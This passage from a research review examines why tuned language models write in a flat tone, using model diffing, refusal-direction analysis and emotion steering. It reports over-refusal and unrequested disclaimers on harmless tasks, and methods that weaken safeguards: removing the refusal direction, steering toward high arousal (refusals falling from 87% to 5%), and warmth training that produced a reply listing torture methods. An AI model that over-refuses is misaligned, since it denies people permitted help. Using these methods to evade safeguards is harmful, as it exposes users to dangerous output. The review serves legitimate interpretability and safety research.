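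To find out whether the features affect the output, the team put the base model's layer 13 activations into the tuned model and then added the tuned contributions of a chosen set of features $S$:

$$h_S=h_{\text{base}}+\sum_{i\in S} f_i\,u_i^{\text{tuned}}$$

They used KL divergence to measure how far the resulting next-token predictions were from the normal tuned model's on 512 conversations, skipping the first token of each reply. Replacing the contributions of all the features closed 59% of the gap over full replies and 78% over the first nine tokens measured.

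The gap in this test reflects only part of the difference between the two models. The tuned model's later layers produce the output in every condition, so the test can't detect changes that tuning made in those layers. For example, if the tuned model still represented anger at layer 13 but ignored it afterwards, the test would not show this.

The first few tokens often determine whether a reply begins with an apology, a refusal or a direct answer, and the crosscoder captures these tokens well. But tone has to last for a whole reply, and over full replies the part of the activations that the crosscoder failed to rebuild closed slightly more of the gap than its features did. Some of what sustains a flat tone could be in that part, which can't be read as a list of features.

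The relative norm did identify features that matter. The team split the 3,176 BatchTopK features with the highest relative norms into two halves. The half more specific to the tuned model closed 50% of the gap over the first nine tokens, and the other half closed 6%. The more specific half contains 1,588 features, but only 134 features were labelled tuned-only, so some of the effect may come from features that the base model has in a weaker form.

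### What the tuned-only features respond to

Several of the 134 features respond to different reasons for refusing. The team tested four of them on the same four prompts: how to build a bomb, why men are so evil, whether sex should hurt, and a statement of dislike for French people. One was active only on the bomb question. A second, which detects stereotypes, was active only on the prompts about men and French people. A third responded to all four, and a fourth responds to harmful content in the user's message. Another feature becomes active after the model has refused.

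Steering showed that two of these features can change what the model writes. When the researchers added the harmful-instructions feature and asked how to make cheese, Gemma wrote that it couldn't provide instructions for making cheese at home, citing safety precautions, and then described the process anyway. With the stereotype feature at five times its highest natural strength, Gemma began with a warning about harmful generalisations before turning to cheese. Both replies are closer to hedging than to refusal, and refusal spillover on a harmless subject would look like this. But the researchers added the features artificially, so these examples don't show that partly active refusal features make ordinary replies cautious.

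The feature closest to emotion responds to questions about the model's own experiences, feelings and preferences. Its activation reached 57.1 on "When were you scared?" but only 15.7 on "When are people scared?", so it responds to who the question is about as well as to fear. Such a feature could help explain why tuned models write freely about a character's feelings but guardedly about their own, as Claude did when the Anthropic team steered it towards anger. However, the feature only just qualifies as specific to the tuned model. Its reconstruction ratio was 0.43, among the highest of the 134, so the base model probably has some of the same information.

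The other features the team describes detect false or missing information, jokes, questions the model lacks the information to answer, and requests to summarise, rewrite, give detail or write to a certain length. Most of these seem to come from training in instruction following, while the refusal features seem to come from safety training. The comparison covers all of Gemma's post-training, so only a feature's content suggests which part of that training produced it.

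None of the 15 features represents muted tone, low intensity or a tendency to hedge. Nearly all of them detect something about the user's message rather than the style of the reply. The nearest match, from the less reliable L1 crosscoder, is a feature for sensitive topics that call for "nuanced, balanced responses". Its activation was 29.2 when the user asked what the model thought about war and 0 when the question was about flowers. But it failed the test for being specific to the tuned model because its reconstruction ratio was 0.590, above the limit of 0.5. The base model may already have recognised these topics, in which case tuning could have taught the model to respond to them in a balanced way without adding a new feature.

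About 40% of the tuned-only features are active mainly on template tokens, the markers that separate the user's message from the reply. In the hybrid model, restoring the tuned activations only at these markers closed about as much of the gap as the 1,588 most specific features did. Much of what makes the model behave as an assistant therefore seems to be in the activations at these markers, which fits the evidence from Llama that political neutrality may depend on the chat format. Some of these features may also count as tuned-only simply because the base model had presumably seen few of these markers in pretraining, so almost anything the tuned model does with them would be new.

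### How a change in tone could escape the search

Minder and colleagues acknowledge that a crosscoder can't distinguish a new feature from an old one that the tuned model uses in different situations. Their L1 crosscoder contained 109 pairs in which a tuned-only feature and a base-only feature had nearly the same direction. In about 60% of these pairs, the two features were active mainly on different texts, so the two models seem to share those concepts but apply them in different contexts. If tuning taught a model to use its existing representation of calm on angry prompts, its tone could become flat without a new direction. This seems plausible for Gemma 2 2B, since Hollowell found that its emotion vectors kept almost the same arrangement after tuning.

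A constant shift would be even harder to see. In the Claude comparison, the simplest explanation of the results was that post-training adds roughly the same vector $\delta$ on every prompt. A crosscoder could represent that change perfectly by setting

$$b_{\text{tuned}}=b_{\text{base}}+\delta,\qquad u_i^{\text{tuned}}=u_i^{\text{base}}\;\text{ for every } i$$

All the features would then be shared, and the whole shift would be in the constant term, which isn't part of the search. Because the team has released its models, a researcher could easily test this by subtracting one constant from the other and projecting the difference onto emotion vectors for Gemma.

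Compression would show up in features outside the tuned-only group. In the simplest case, if tuning shortens a feature's direction to a fraction $k$ of its base length, the relative norm becomes $k/2$. A feature that lost up to 20% of its length would stay in the shared group. In the first section's example, tuning reduced the emotional range to a third, which would give a relative norm of about 0.17, between the base-only and shared groups. About 11,000 of the BatchTopK features have no label because they fall in the gaps between the groups, though some of these may be inactive. Minder and colleagues concentrated on the tuned-only features and left the shared and base-only ones largely unexplored. To look for compression, researchers would need to find the features for anger, joy and other emotions and check whether their relative norms are low compared with those of other features. They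 would need this comparison because the tuned model's activations are longer overall, which raises all the values.

The search also covered a single layer of a small model. The paper individually describes only 15 of the 134 features, so one of the other 119 could still concern tone.

### Comparing models from different developers

A crosscoder can also compare two unrelated models. Jiralerspong and Bricken (2026) were the first to do this, in *Cross-Architecture Model Diffing with Crosscoders*. They compared Llama 3.1 8B Instruct with Qwen3-8B, and OpenAI's GPT-OSS-20B with a version of Qwen3-8B from DeepSeek. The models split text into tokens differently, so they matched stretches of text (such as "1989", which one model might split in two) and used the activation at the end of each stretch.

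The crosscoder reserves 5% of its 131,072 features for each model and fixes the other model's directions for those features at zero. On artificial data with known answers, this design recovered more of the concepts exclusive to one model than an ordinary crosscoder did, but it usually also produced more false positives.

Several of the exclusive features concern political subjects:

| Feature | Model | Effect of adding it | Effect of subtracting it |
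|---|---|---|---|
| Alignment with the Chinese Communist Party | Qwen3-8B | Propaganda about Tiananmen Square, where the model normally refuses | A more truthful answer |
| American exceptionalism | Llama 3.1 8B | A strong assertion of American superiority in place of a balanced answer | No interpretable change |
| Copyright refusal | GPT-OSS-20B | Refusal to give a sandwich recipe on copyright grounds | Fewer refusals, but mostly invented text |

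Jiralerspong and Bricken's push on a single feature in Llama turned a balanced reply into a partisan one. Tam's single-feature pushes in the same tuned model left the replies mostly neutral, and Tam claims that the model's political representations no longer reach its output. The strength of the push may explain the difference. At strength 1, Jiralerspong and Bricken add a feature at the highest level they observed in their data, and they tested this feature at strengths up to 10. The model may never reach such levels by itself.

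These features show how political commitments differ between tuned models, but not how tuning affected either model. The researchers make no claims about whether a feature came from deliberate training or from the data. They also had difficulty applying their method to base and tuned versions of one model. The feature for alignment with the Chinese Communist Party appeared in all five training runs, but the one for American exceptionalism appeared in only four.

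Most of the exclusive features did not correspond to a meaningful difference in behaviour. To choose which to study, the researchers had Claude Opus 4.1 flag features related to discrimination, censorship, deception, violence and other concerning patterns. Claude might well have skipped a feature for restrained or unemotional writing as harmless.

Another of their results suggests that broad traits may not appear as single features. They computed directions in Llama for evil, sycophancy and a tendency to hallucinate, then compared each with all 131,072 features. The best matches had cosine similarities of only 0.35, 0.38 and 0.26. Even the closest match, for sycophancy, accounts for only about 14% of that direction's squared length. If flat tone is such a trait, researchers reading features one at a time could miss it even if the crosscoder had captured all its parts.

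### Asking a language model to compare the replies

A much simpler approach is to show a language model pairs of replies and ask how they differ. Kempf, Schrodi and colleagues tested this in *Simple LLM Baselines Are Competitive for Model Diffing* (2026), using replies to 1,000 real user prompts from WildChat. Gemini 2.5 Flash listed the differences in each pair, software grouped similar ones, and Gemini summarised each group as a hypothesis, such as "gives shorter answers". A judge model then checked the hypotheses on 500 new prompts.

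For comparison, the team used a sparse autoencoder method. They fed the same replies to a separate model, Llama 3.3 70B, and looked for features that were active more often on one model's replies than on the other's. Neither method examined the internals of the models being compared, so the study doesn't show how a crosscoder would have performed.

The two methods' hypotheses applied, and identified the right model, at similar rates. The methods differed more in the kind of hypothesis they produced. When two versions of Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite differed in their use of tables, the language model produced the hypothesis that one "uses tables to present organized and structured information", while the autoencoder method found more pipe and hyphen characters. In another test, on a version of Qwen fine-tuned on risky financial advice, only the language model detected that average reply length had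 fallen from about 496 tokens to 68. Kempf and colleagues therefore recommend using the language model for broad changes such as length or tone.

They also tried a method that finds the tokens where two models' predictions disagree most, relative to how uncertain both models are. On a request for an anniversary message, the most notable disagreement between the two Gemini versions was whether to use headings or bold text. The causal test on Gemma 2 also measured differences in next-token predictions, so the features that closed 59% of that gap could have done so partly by restoring the assistant's formatting, with little effect on its tone.

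Comparing replies can't reveal a trait that the replies don't show. The team tested a version of Gemma 2 9B trained to assume that every user was a woman, and neither method detected the assumption. Only 57 of the 1,000 prompts were likely to bring it out. Even on those, fewer than 7% of replies reflected it, a rate not significantly different from the original model's. Flat tone should be easier to detect because it is visible in the text, but only if the prompts call for emotion. A random sample of user requests may contain few eulogies or angry letters, so anyone searching for flat tone would need to add them deliberately.

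## Whether flat tone is a side effect of refusal

Refusal spillover is the idea that a refusal signal too weak to prevent an answer can still make the answer more cautious. Minder and colleagues produced something like this in Gemma 2 by artificially amplifying refusal triggers, but nobody seems to have tested whether it happens in ordinary replies. Related work from 2025 and 2026 suggests that spillover explains some cautious wording, but probably not most of it. In one comparison, the two models that added the most warnings almost never refused.

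### What spillover predicts

Let $r(x)$ be the strength of the refusal signal just before the model replies to prompt $x$, measured as a projection onto a refusal direction. In the simplest version, the model refuses whenever $r(x)$ is above some threshold. Spillover is a claim about the prompts below that threshold:

$$I(x)=I_0(x)-b\,r(x),\qquad b>0$$

Here $I(x)$ is the intensity of the answer and $I_0(x)$ is the intensity it would have had with no refusal signal.

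Confirming that flat tone is a side effect of refusal would take two results. Among prompts the model answers, a stronger refusal signal should predict a flatter reply, and changing the signal without changing the prompt should change the tone. The correlation isn't enough by itself. A question about knife wounds may raise the refusal signal and separately lead the model to write carefully, so the signal and flatness would be correlated even if the signal had no effect on tone ($b = 0$).

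The steering test can also mislead because removing refusal changes which prompts the model answers. Suppose a model answers 90 of 100 prompts with an average emotional intensity of 5 and refuses the ten on the most sensitive subjects. With the refusal signal removed, it answers those ten as well, with an average intensity of 3. The overall average drops to 4.8, which looks like a flatter tone even though the original 90 answers haven't changed. Researchers should therefore compare only the prompts that the model answers in both conditions. They could also add a little of the refusal signal while the model answers harmless prompts and see whether its replies become flat before it starts refusing. This wouldn't require weakening the model's safeguards.

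### More than one refusal direction

In 2024, Arditi and colleagues reported that a single direction controls whether a chat model refuses. In *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models*, Joad, Hawasly and colleagues (2026) computed a separate direction for each of 11 sets of prompts. Some sets contained harmful requests, such as hate speech or help with a crime. Others contained questions too vague to answer, tasks beyond the model's abilities, questions that treated it as human, or harmless requests that it might refuse by mistake. In Gemma 2 9B, pairs of these directions typically had a cosine similarity of 0.4 to 0.6, and a few pairs were nearly unrelated.

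Yet pushing Gemma, Llama or Qwen along almost any of the directions had the same effect. Refusals of harmful and harmless requests rose together, usually to 85% or more. A simple model shows how different directions can do this. Suppose each direction $r_i$ has length 1 and consists of a shared part $c$ and a part $s_i$ of its own, at right angles to $c$ and to the other $s_j$:

$$r_i=c+s_i,\qquad r_i\cdot r_j=\lVert c\rVert^2$$

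If the similarity between directions is 0.5, the shared part $c$ has a length of about 0.71. A push along any $r_i$ therefore moves the activation equally far along $c$. The shared part could determine whether the model refuses, while $s_i$ affects how it refuses. Using sparse autoencoders, Joad and colleagues found a similar structure, with a small core of features common to all the sets and many features specific to one or a few.

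The directions produced different styles of refusal. The direction from questions that treated the model as human led it to stress that it was an AI, while the one from vague questions led to short expressions of confusion. Others led to moral judgements or professional disclaimers. If refusal spills over into answers, the tone may depend on which direction is partly active, so testing only one direction could miss the effect. Joad and colleagues labelled each reply only as a refusal or not, so they didn't measure the tone of the answers the model still gave under weaker pushes.

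The direction for mistaken refusals matters most here, because people usually notice flat tone in answers to harmless requests. In *Over-Refusal and Representation Subspaces*, Maskey, Dras and Naseem (2026) compared mistaken and justified refusals in Llama 3.1 8B. The model typically refused by mistake when a harmless task had alarming content, such as classifying the sentiment of a sentence about killing someone. Refusals of harmful requests shared one direction across tasks, while mistaken refusals had a direction that varied with the task and needed more dimensions to describe. The activations for mistakenly refused prompts also lay close to those for answered prompts from the same task, rather than grouping with those for harmful prompts.

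The average direction for mistaken refusals had a cosine similarity of 0.41 with the direction for refusals of harmful requests. Joad and colleagues usually found similarities in this range between refusal directions in another model, so the figure alone doesn't show that mistaken refusals are unusually distinct. The variation between tasks is better evidence that they are. Maskey and colleagues also trained a probe that separated the two types of refusal almost perfectly from the first layer, but they warn that it may have detected differences in wording, since the prompts came from different datasets.

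These results make a negative finding about spillover hard to interpret. At a similarity of 0.41, the harmful-refusal direction captures about 17% of the squared length of the average direction for mistaken refusals. A researcher who projected harmless prompts onto the harmful-refusal direction and found no link with flat tone would have missed most of the signal for mistaken refusals.

### Recognising harm without refusing

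A model can also recognise that a request is harmful without refusing it. *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately* (2025) describes separate directions for the two. Pushing a model along the harmfulness direction can make it interpret a harmless instruction as harmful, while pushing it along the refusal direction tends to make it refuse without changing whether it judges the instruction harmful. A post summarising the work, *LLMs encode harmfulness and refusal separately*, adds that a model may refuse an instruction it judges harmless.

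*DataShield* (Zhang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar separation in Llama 3 8B. In the middle layers, the directions for perceived harmfulness and for compliance were nearly at right angles. Further training on ordinary, harmless instructions made the model comply with more harmful requests, but its activations still distinguished harmful requests from harmless ones.

The near-right angle is weaker evidence than the steering results. Zhang, Zhou and colleagues computed the harmfulness direction from the last token of each prompt. *Identically Trained Language Models Break on Different Jailbreaks* (2026) found that in 71 of 75 training runs, readings along a direction computed at that position mostly depended on which token ended the instruction. In that dataset, 84% of the harmful instructions ended in a word rather than punctuation, compared with 19% of the harmless ones. A direction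 that mainly detects punctuation would also be nearly at right angles to compliance.

If a model represents perceived harmfulness and refusal separately, perceiving harm could make its writing cautious even without the refusal signal. Flatness would still correlate with the refusal signal, because harmful-looking prompts tend to increase both, but removing that signal wouldn't restore the tone. Researchers could tell the two explanations apart by steering a model slightly along the harmfulness and refusal directions, one at a time, on harmless prompts and scoring the emotional intensity of its answers.

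### Alarming words in harmless requests

Flat tone can be a side effect of refusal only if the refusal signal varies by degree and rises on harmless prompts. Zhang, Zandsalimy and Sushmita (2026) provide good evidence for both in *Which Words a Model Fears*. They added single alarming words to prompts and measured how the model's activations changed just before its reply. Different words moved the activations in a similar direction, and larger pushes in that direction produced more refusals in all eight models they tested.

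The researchers ranked 71,583 words by how far each moved one Qwen model's activations in this direction. Sexual terms, slurs and words for violent crime were near the top. They then added each of the ten highest-ranked words to 20 harmless prompts that the model had refused less than 1% of the time. This raised the refusal rate by 37 percentage points more than adding neutral words did. In a separate test on harmless requests that the eight models tended to refuse, replacing one word with a synonym lowered the refusal rate by 3 to 28 percentage points.

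The model may have been responding to a changed request, not just to an alarming word. In 98.6% of its refusals in the ten-word test, it treated the added word as part of the request. The effect could be smaller when someone uses an alarming word for an ordinary reason, such as asking for a tribute to a murder victim.

Zhang, Zandsalimy and Sushmita counted only explicit refusals and didn't score the tone of the answers. A word that raises the chance of refusal from 10% to 40% might also make the remaining answers more guarded, or it might leave them unchanged. Their experiment could easily be extended to find out, since they sampled at least ten replies to each prompt and many were answers.

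Emotional requests could be tested in a similar way. *EmoRSS* (2026) pairs 512 requests with versions that open with a first-person statement of distress, to see whether distress changes the model's refusal signal. It scores each reply on whether it gives real help. Also scoring the emotional intensity of the helpful replies would make it a direct test of spillover.

### Warnings without refusals

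The closest existing test of spillover uses court documents. In *Measuring & Mitigating Over-Alignment for LLMs in Multilingual Criminal Law Courts*, Wuhrmann, Stein and colleagues (2026) asked five open models to translate or summarise 100 passages from Swiss criminal rulings, most of them about sexual offences. Three judge models labelled each output for refusal and, separately, for disclaimers, which are warnings about the content added to a completed task.

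| Model | Refusals, summaries | Refusals, translations | Disclaimers, summaries | Disclaimers, translations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B | 7.2% | 6.4% | 3.7% | 9.4% |
| GPT-OSS 20B | 14.7% | 7.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Apertus 70B | 0.0% | 0.2% | 10.5% | 8.1% |
| Qwen3 32B | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Gemma 4 31B | 0.0% | 0.2% | 8.2% | 26.5% |

GPT-OSS refused most often and never added a disclaimer, while Gemma and Apertus did almost the reverse. This could be because some developers train their models to warn and others train them to refuse. But even within one model, Llama, more refusals did not mean more disclaimers. Llama refused more often when translating into French than into German (13.6% against 1.9%), yet added disclaimers less often (8.7% against 11.7%). Even among the translations it completed, disclaimers were slightly more common in German (about 12% against 10%).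 A single signal with a single threshold can't easily produce that pattern.

Wuhrmann and colleagues then removed the refusal signal from Llama. Refusals on the court documents fell from 6.8% to zero, while disclaimers fell from 7.9% to 5.1%. Some of the caution in Llama's answers therefore seems to depend on the refusal signal, as we would expect from spillover, but much of it remained without the signal. Removing the signal also made the model much more vulnerable to harmful requests.

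The size of the effect is uncertain. The remaining disclaimers include any on passages that Llama had previously refused, and those passages may be especially likely to attract warnings. If they are, disclaimers on the other passages fell by more than the averages suggest. But the starting figure of 7.9% is higher than the average of Llama's two disclaimer rates in the table, which is about 6.6%. Measured from 6.6%, the fall is only about a fifth.

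A disclaimer is also different from a flat tone. In one example, a model adds to its summary that the passage "describes a horrific act of sexual abuse", which judges the act more strongly than the court's neutral prose does. The experiment shows what happens to one kind of caution when the refusal signal disappears, but it doesn't measure emotional intensity.

Fafuła (2026) found a broader effect in *Abliteration Is Not a Scalpel*, using stock market forecasts, a task the original models never refused. Versions with refusal removed made more optimistic forecasts and used fewer words of uncertainty, but more qualifiers such as "although" and "despite". This partly supports spillover, because a change aimed at refusals altered the wording of ordinary answers. However, removing a direction can disturb other things the model represents along it, and stated confidence rose in one model family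 and fell in the other.

### How models word their refusals

*You Shouldn't Have Asked* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) found that outright refusals don't sound tentative, although we might expect them to if a weak refusal signal makes answers flat and tentative. The study classified the wording of 16 models' replies to 200 harmful prompts. About 90% of the refusals were explicit, and none contained a hedge. In 70% of them, the model gave an ethical reason, and it often described the request itself as wrong. Apologies appeared in more than 90% of refusals by OpenAI's and Anthropic's models in early 2024, but in only 0% to 4% by early 2026.

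Refusals of this kind express strong judgements, so they aren't flat in the sense of low intensity. If their tone spilled over into other answers, we might expect those answers to sound preachy instead of bland. This counts against spillover as a general explanation of flat tone and suggests that hedging and refusing are different styles.

The lack of hedges is limited evidence. Li, Wang and colleagues defined a hedge as a phrase that softens the refusal, and they looked for hedges only in replies that didn't comply. They would have counted a full answer surrounded by caveats as compliance and missed the caveats. They also didn't analyse the wording of the replies that complied in part, which were about 4% of the total. Finally, the prompts were clearly harmful, and a strong refusal signal may affect wording differently from a weak one.

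### When evasive answers count as refusals

Whether flat tone appears to come from refusal also depends on how researchers define refusal. In *Refusal Steering*, García-Ferrero, Montero and Orus (2025) studied Chinese models' replies to politically sensitive questions. They count replies that change the subject or leave out important information as refusals. They also count a Qwen model's reply that contains no refusal phrase but praises the government's support for a "healthy, positive" internet and describes public discourse in China as vibrant. This is reasonable because such a reply withholds what the user asked for, but a study of tone needs to separate withholding an answer from answering in a different tone, and this label combines them.

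The combination carries over into any direction computed from those labels. Let $d_{\text{decline}}$ be the average difference between open refusals and ordinary answers, and $d_{\text{evade}}$ the average difference between evasive replies and the same ordinary answers. If a share $q$ of the labelled refusals are evasive, the resulting direction is

$$d=(1-q)\,d_{\text{decline}}+q\,d_{\text{evade}}$$

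Removing $d$ could make replies less evasive even if evasion were unrelated to refusal, and this would look like proof of spillover. The neutral political answers that Tam studied in Llama could also be counted as refusals if a judge considered them evasive.

Defining refusal too narrowly can cause a similar mistake. If only stock phrases such as "I can't help" count as refusals, a reply that avoids the question is counted as an answer. Such replies may be bland and have a strong refusal signal, so the signal could predict flat tone among the "answers" because some of them are really refusals.

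Other studies classify refusals differently. The rubric in *Not All Eval-Awareness Is Equal* (2026) treats avoidance as refusal but counts an answer that expresses concern as compliance if it contains the requested content. *Jagged Judges* (2026) uses separate judges to score refusal and hedging, each on a five-point scale.

| Study | What counts as a refusal | How the study treats a cautious full answer |
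|---|---|---|
| García-Ferrero and colleagues | Declining, deflecting, omitting information or giving a state-aligned account | No separate label |
| *Not All Eval-Awareness Is Equal* | Declining or avoiding the request | As compliance |
| Zhang, Zandsalimy and Sushmita | Saying that the assistant can't, won't or may not do it | As an answer |
| Wuhrmann and colleagues | Declining for content or ethical reasons | Separate label for disclaimers |
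| *Jagged Judges* | Not attempting the task | Separate scale for hedging |

Only the last two approaches could show that an answer had become more cautious without becoming a refusal. A test of flat tone would also need to score emotional intensity, which neither approach does.

### Anger during refusals

Refusal and emotion are still connected in some ways. Sofroniew and colleagues found that Claude's "angry" vector activates during some refusals of harmful requests. In one example, a user wanted to increase spending among young, lower-income players of a game with chance-based rewards. The vector was active while Claude reasoned about the harm to vulnerable people, somewhat less active during the refusal, and much less active when Claude offered other help.

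This fits the judgemental wording of many refusals, but it fits poorly with the idea that flat tone spills over from refusals. Anger that leaked into ordinary answers would presumably make them more heated. The drop between reasoning and reply could mean that Claude holds back the anger when it addresses the user, or that the reasoning contains more discussion of harm. The researchers found the example among the transcripts with the highest readings, so it doesn't show how often refusals involve anger.

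Emotion can also influence refusal. Sofroniew and colleagues cite earlier work in which steering a model with emotion directions changed how often it refused. Refusal readings and tone could therefore be correlated because the model's representation of emotion affects whether it refuses.

### Warmth and compliance

Training a model to be warmer often makes it refuse less. In *Low-Agreeableness Persona Conditioning for Safe LLM Fine-Tuning*, Cheung and Yang (2026) trained four models on a standard collection of empathetic conversations and tested them on 300 harmful requests. They also measured the cosine similarity between a direction for warmth and one for compliance with harmful requests. A high similarity would mean that pushing a model towards warmth also pushes it towards compliance.

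| Model | Harmful compliance before | Harmful compliance after | Warmth–compliance similarity before |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 40% | 75% | 0.074 |
| Mistral 7B | 60% | 88% | 0.028 |
| SmolLM3 3B | 37% | 59% | 0.049 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 94% | 90% | 0.846 |

The warmth and compliance directions were highly similar only in Llama, the only model that didn't become more compliant. Llama had little room to become more compliant, but the other three models became much more so even though the two directions were almost unrelated in them. Overlap between the directions therefore can't be the main reason that empathetic training weakened refusals. Cheung and Yang describe this part of their work as exploratory.

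Part of the apparent increase in compliance may come from the scoring, which counted a reply as compliant if it contained none of about 30 stock refusal phrases. A model that has learned to speak warmly may refuse in other words. But at least one warm reply was harmful. When asked how to torture someone, the model listed methods and assured the user that it was there for them.

Cheung and Yang argue that the training data link warmth to compliance because empathetic conversations rarely require the assistant to be both kind and firm. To test this, they rewrote ordinary conversations so that the users were blunt and disagreeable and the assistant stayed warm while calming things down. Models trained on these conversations became warmer than before, and they complied with fewer harmful requests than models trained on ordinary warm replies. After the researchers corrected for testing four models,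 the difference in compliance on the 300 harmful requests was statistically significant only for Llama. This is tentative evidence that the link between warmth and weaker refusals depends on the conversations a model learns from.

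## Restoring tone without weakening safety

Researchers who correct a model's flat tone have to test more than tone, because training a model to be warmer can also make it refuse less. Steering can make tuned models write more emotionally, often very reliably, but it can also change how often they refuse, how readily they agree with users and what they choose later. No published correction seems to have restored tone and passed tests of all three.

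### A remedy for each cause

The right correction depends on what flattened the model's tone. As the first section showed, applying the same correction to every prompt can undo a shift, while undoing compression requires widening the differences between prompts. If emotion directions no longer affect the output, developers would have to retrain that connection, perhaps with preference pairs like the 280 that made Gemma's responses calmer. If the model has lost the emotion concept, they would have to teach it again. Reducing refusal spillover requires better recognition of harmless requests, but mistaken refusals vary too much between tasks for one adjustment to fix them all. The relaxed KL penalty changes the training objective, but it was originally tested only on summaries.

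Another method sets the activation to a chosen level. Ogasawara, Oozeer and colleagues (2026), in *Orthogonal and Parametrized Multi-Attribute Steering of LLMs*, replace the usual fixed push with

$$h'=h+(t-h\cdot v)\,v$$

where $t$ is the target position along direction $v$. This makes the strength of a trait easier to interpret, but it would be a poor cure for compression. In the first section's example, the angry, neutral and joyful texts had compressed readings of −1, 0 and +1. Setting $t=2$ would move all three to +2 and remove the remaining differences between them.

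### Steering towards six emotions

Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Do LLMs "Feel"?*, steered Llama 3.2 3B Instruct towards anger, sadness, happiness, fear, surprise and disgust. They instructed the model to reply in each emotion to 480 short event descriptions that contained no emotion words, and used its activations to compute a direction for each emotion. They then dropped the instruction and added the direction at layers 11 to 20, on the last token of the user's message. On a separate test set of the same size, GPT-4o-mini judged that the reply's style matched the target emotion 91.22% of the time. The match rate was lowest for surprise, at 67.71%.

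The team also identified the neurons and attention heads that contributed most to each emotion and combined them into "emotion circuits" spread across the layers. Adding emotion-specific activity only to these components raised the success rate to 99.65%.

The judge gave only a yes or no on style, so a mildly irritated reply and a furious one could both count as successes. The score also didn't measure accuracy or fluency. Instructing the model to express the emotion in its reply worked 98.96% of the time. This tuned model could still write emotionally when asked, so any correction should have to beat a plain instruction.

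The results for Qwen 2.5 7B Instruct were very different:

| Target emotion | Instruction | Steering | Circuits at double strength |
|---|---|---|---|
| Happiness | 91% | 93% | 87% |
| Surprise | 94% | 93% | 95% |
| Disgust | 88% | 4% | 100% |
| Sadness | 87% | 5% | 57% |
| Fear | 94% | 0% | 41% |
| Anger | 96% | 1% | 18% |

The table only weakly supports Wang and colleagues' suggestion that safety alignment makes Qwen resist negative emotions, which would be direct evidence that safety training interferes with emotion. Qwen wrote angrily when instructed to, and the circuit method produced disgust every time. Another team made the same model's replies angrier by steering at the final layer. Steering may therefore have failed largely because of the method used. Disconnection could also explain the failure, and researchers could test this by applying the same steering to the base version of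 Qwen.

### Good news and bad news at different depths

A correction might also need to act at different layers for different emotions. *Negative Before Positive* (Venkatesh, 2026) tested tuned versions of Llama 3.2 1B, Qwen 2.5 1.5B and Qwen 2.5 3B. Each test used positive, negative and neutral versions of a message, such as being accepted to a PhD programme, being rejected by it and receiving an email from it. Venkatesh ran each model on the neutral version while copying in activations from the positive or negative one, a method called activation patching, and recorded which layer changed the output most.

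The measure was the average log-probability of words such as "congratulations" and "happy" as the next word, minus the average for words such as "okay", "noted" and "sorry". The effect peaked 53% to 66% of the way through the network for good news and 14% to 27% of the way through for bad news.

The finding about bad news is less secure than it looks. Venkatesh defines the peak as the layer with the maximum change in score, but bad news should lower the score. Unless the calculation used absolute values, which the definition doesn't mention, the "peak" could be the layer where bad news had the least effect. Also, most of the supposedly negative words are emotionally flat. A reply that begins "Noted" would lower the score just as a sympathetic "sorry" would, so the measure can't separate sadness from flatness. Venkatesh found the same overall direction of effect using word lists with clearly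 negative terms, but used those lists to check only the scores, not the layers.

Steering along the good-news direction moved 92% to 100% of neutral prompts towards positive words. The bad-news direction had a strong effect in Llama but a weak one in the Qwen models. Venkatesh measured only next-word probabilities, so we don't know how a whole steered reply would read or whether it would stay fluent.

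### Stronger emotion and lost meaning

In *Controllable Affective Generation via Latent Vector Steering*, Yong, Chang and colleagues (2026) tried to control both which emotion a reply expresses and how strongly. They steered two tuned Qwen 2.5 models and Llama 3.1 8B Instruct towards eight emotions, with 80 test scenarios for each. GPT-4o scored the emotion in each reply from 0 to 100. For the smaller Qwen model, they also measured how much of the unsteered reply's meaning the steered reply kept, using sentence-embedding similarity (1 means identical) and a GPT-4o rating out of 100.

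| Steering strength | Emotion score | Embedding similarity | GPT-4o similarity |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 69.5 | 1.000 | 100.0 |
| 5 | 72.5 | 0.918 | 90.6 |
| 10 | 76.2 | 0.887 | 86.9 |
| 50 | 84.2 | 0.801 | 76.8 |

The first row compares each unsteered reply with itself. Because the team sampled replies at random, two unsteered replies to the same prompt would also differ, which could explain part of the first drop but not the continued fall as the steering gets stronger. Stronger emotion therefore came with a real change in content, though some change is unavoidable when a reply becomes more emotional.

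Yong and colleagues steered only the final layer, just before the model scores each possible next word. If $W$ is the matrix that turns activations into those scores, then apart from a rescaling step,

$$W(h+\alpha v)=Wh+\alpha\,Wv$$

The last term is the same whatever the prompt, so the push mainly raises the scores of certain words by a fixed amount. It can make the vocabulary sadder or angrier, but it affects the earlier layers only through the words the model has already written. Its success is therefore weak evidence about where flat tone comes from.

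The method for computing the vectors is also puzzling. For each scenario, the team takes the difference between an emotional and a neutral reply, then subtracts the average difference for that emotion. Most other studies would use that average as the emotion vector, but the team takes its final vector from the remainder, which the paper describes as noise. Since the emotion scores improved, the code may differ from the printed formulas.

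In an adaptive version, a small network sets the strength of the push for each scenario. On 500 mental health consultation questions, this version raised an automated score for emotional richness from 58.3 to 69.7 in Llama and from 66.1 to 78.8 in Qwen. Completeness scores fell by at most half a point, and professionalism scores rose slightly. In a separate check, GPT-4o's emotion scores correlated with human ratings at 0.75 on average but at only 0.57 for sadness, one of the emotions that matter most in this setting.

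None of these three studies steered a base model. They show that researchers can add emotion to a tuned model's output, but not that post-training had taken it away.

### Raising arousal can remove refusals

Tuning mainly removed agitated emotions in the story experiment, but restoring them by raising arousal could make a model less safe. *Valence-Arousal Subspace in LLMs* (Sun, Yan and colleagues, 2026) computed a valence axis and an arousal axis from 27 emotion directions in Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, then steered the model along each. The strongest push towards high arousal cut refusals on HarmBench, a set of harmful requests, from 87% to 5%. The strongest push towards low arousal raised refusals on two tests of needless refusal, from 20% to 86% and from 8% to 86%. Random directions had no systematic effect, and the arousal pattern also appeared in two Qwen3 models.

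On neutral prompts, the same maximum push raised the arousal of the text by only 0.5 on a scale from 1 to 5. The model became modestly livelier but lost almost all of its refusals. Weaker pushes removed fewer refusals, but refusal changed fairly steadily with strength, so there was no obvious range in which the model became livelier without losing refusals.

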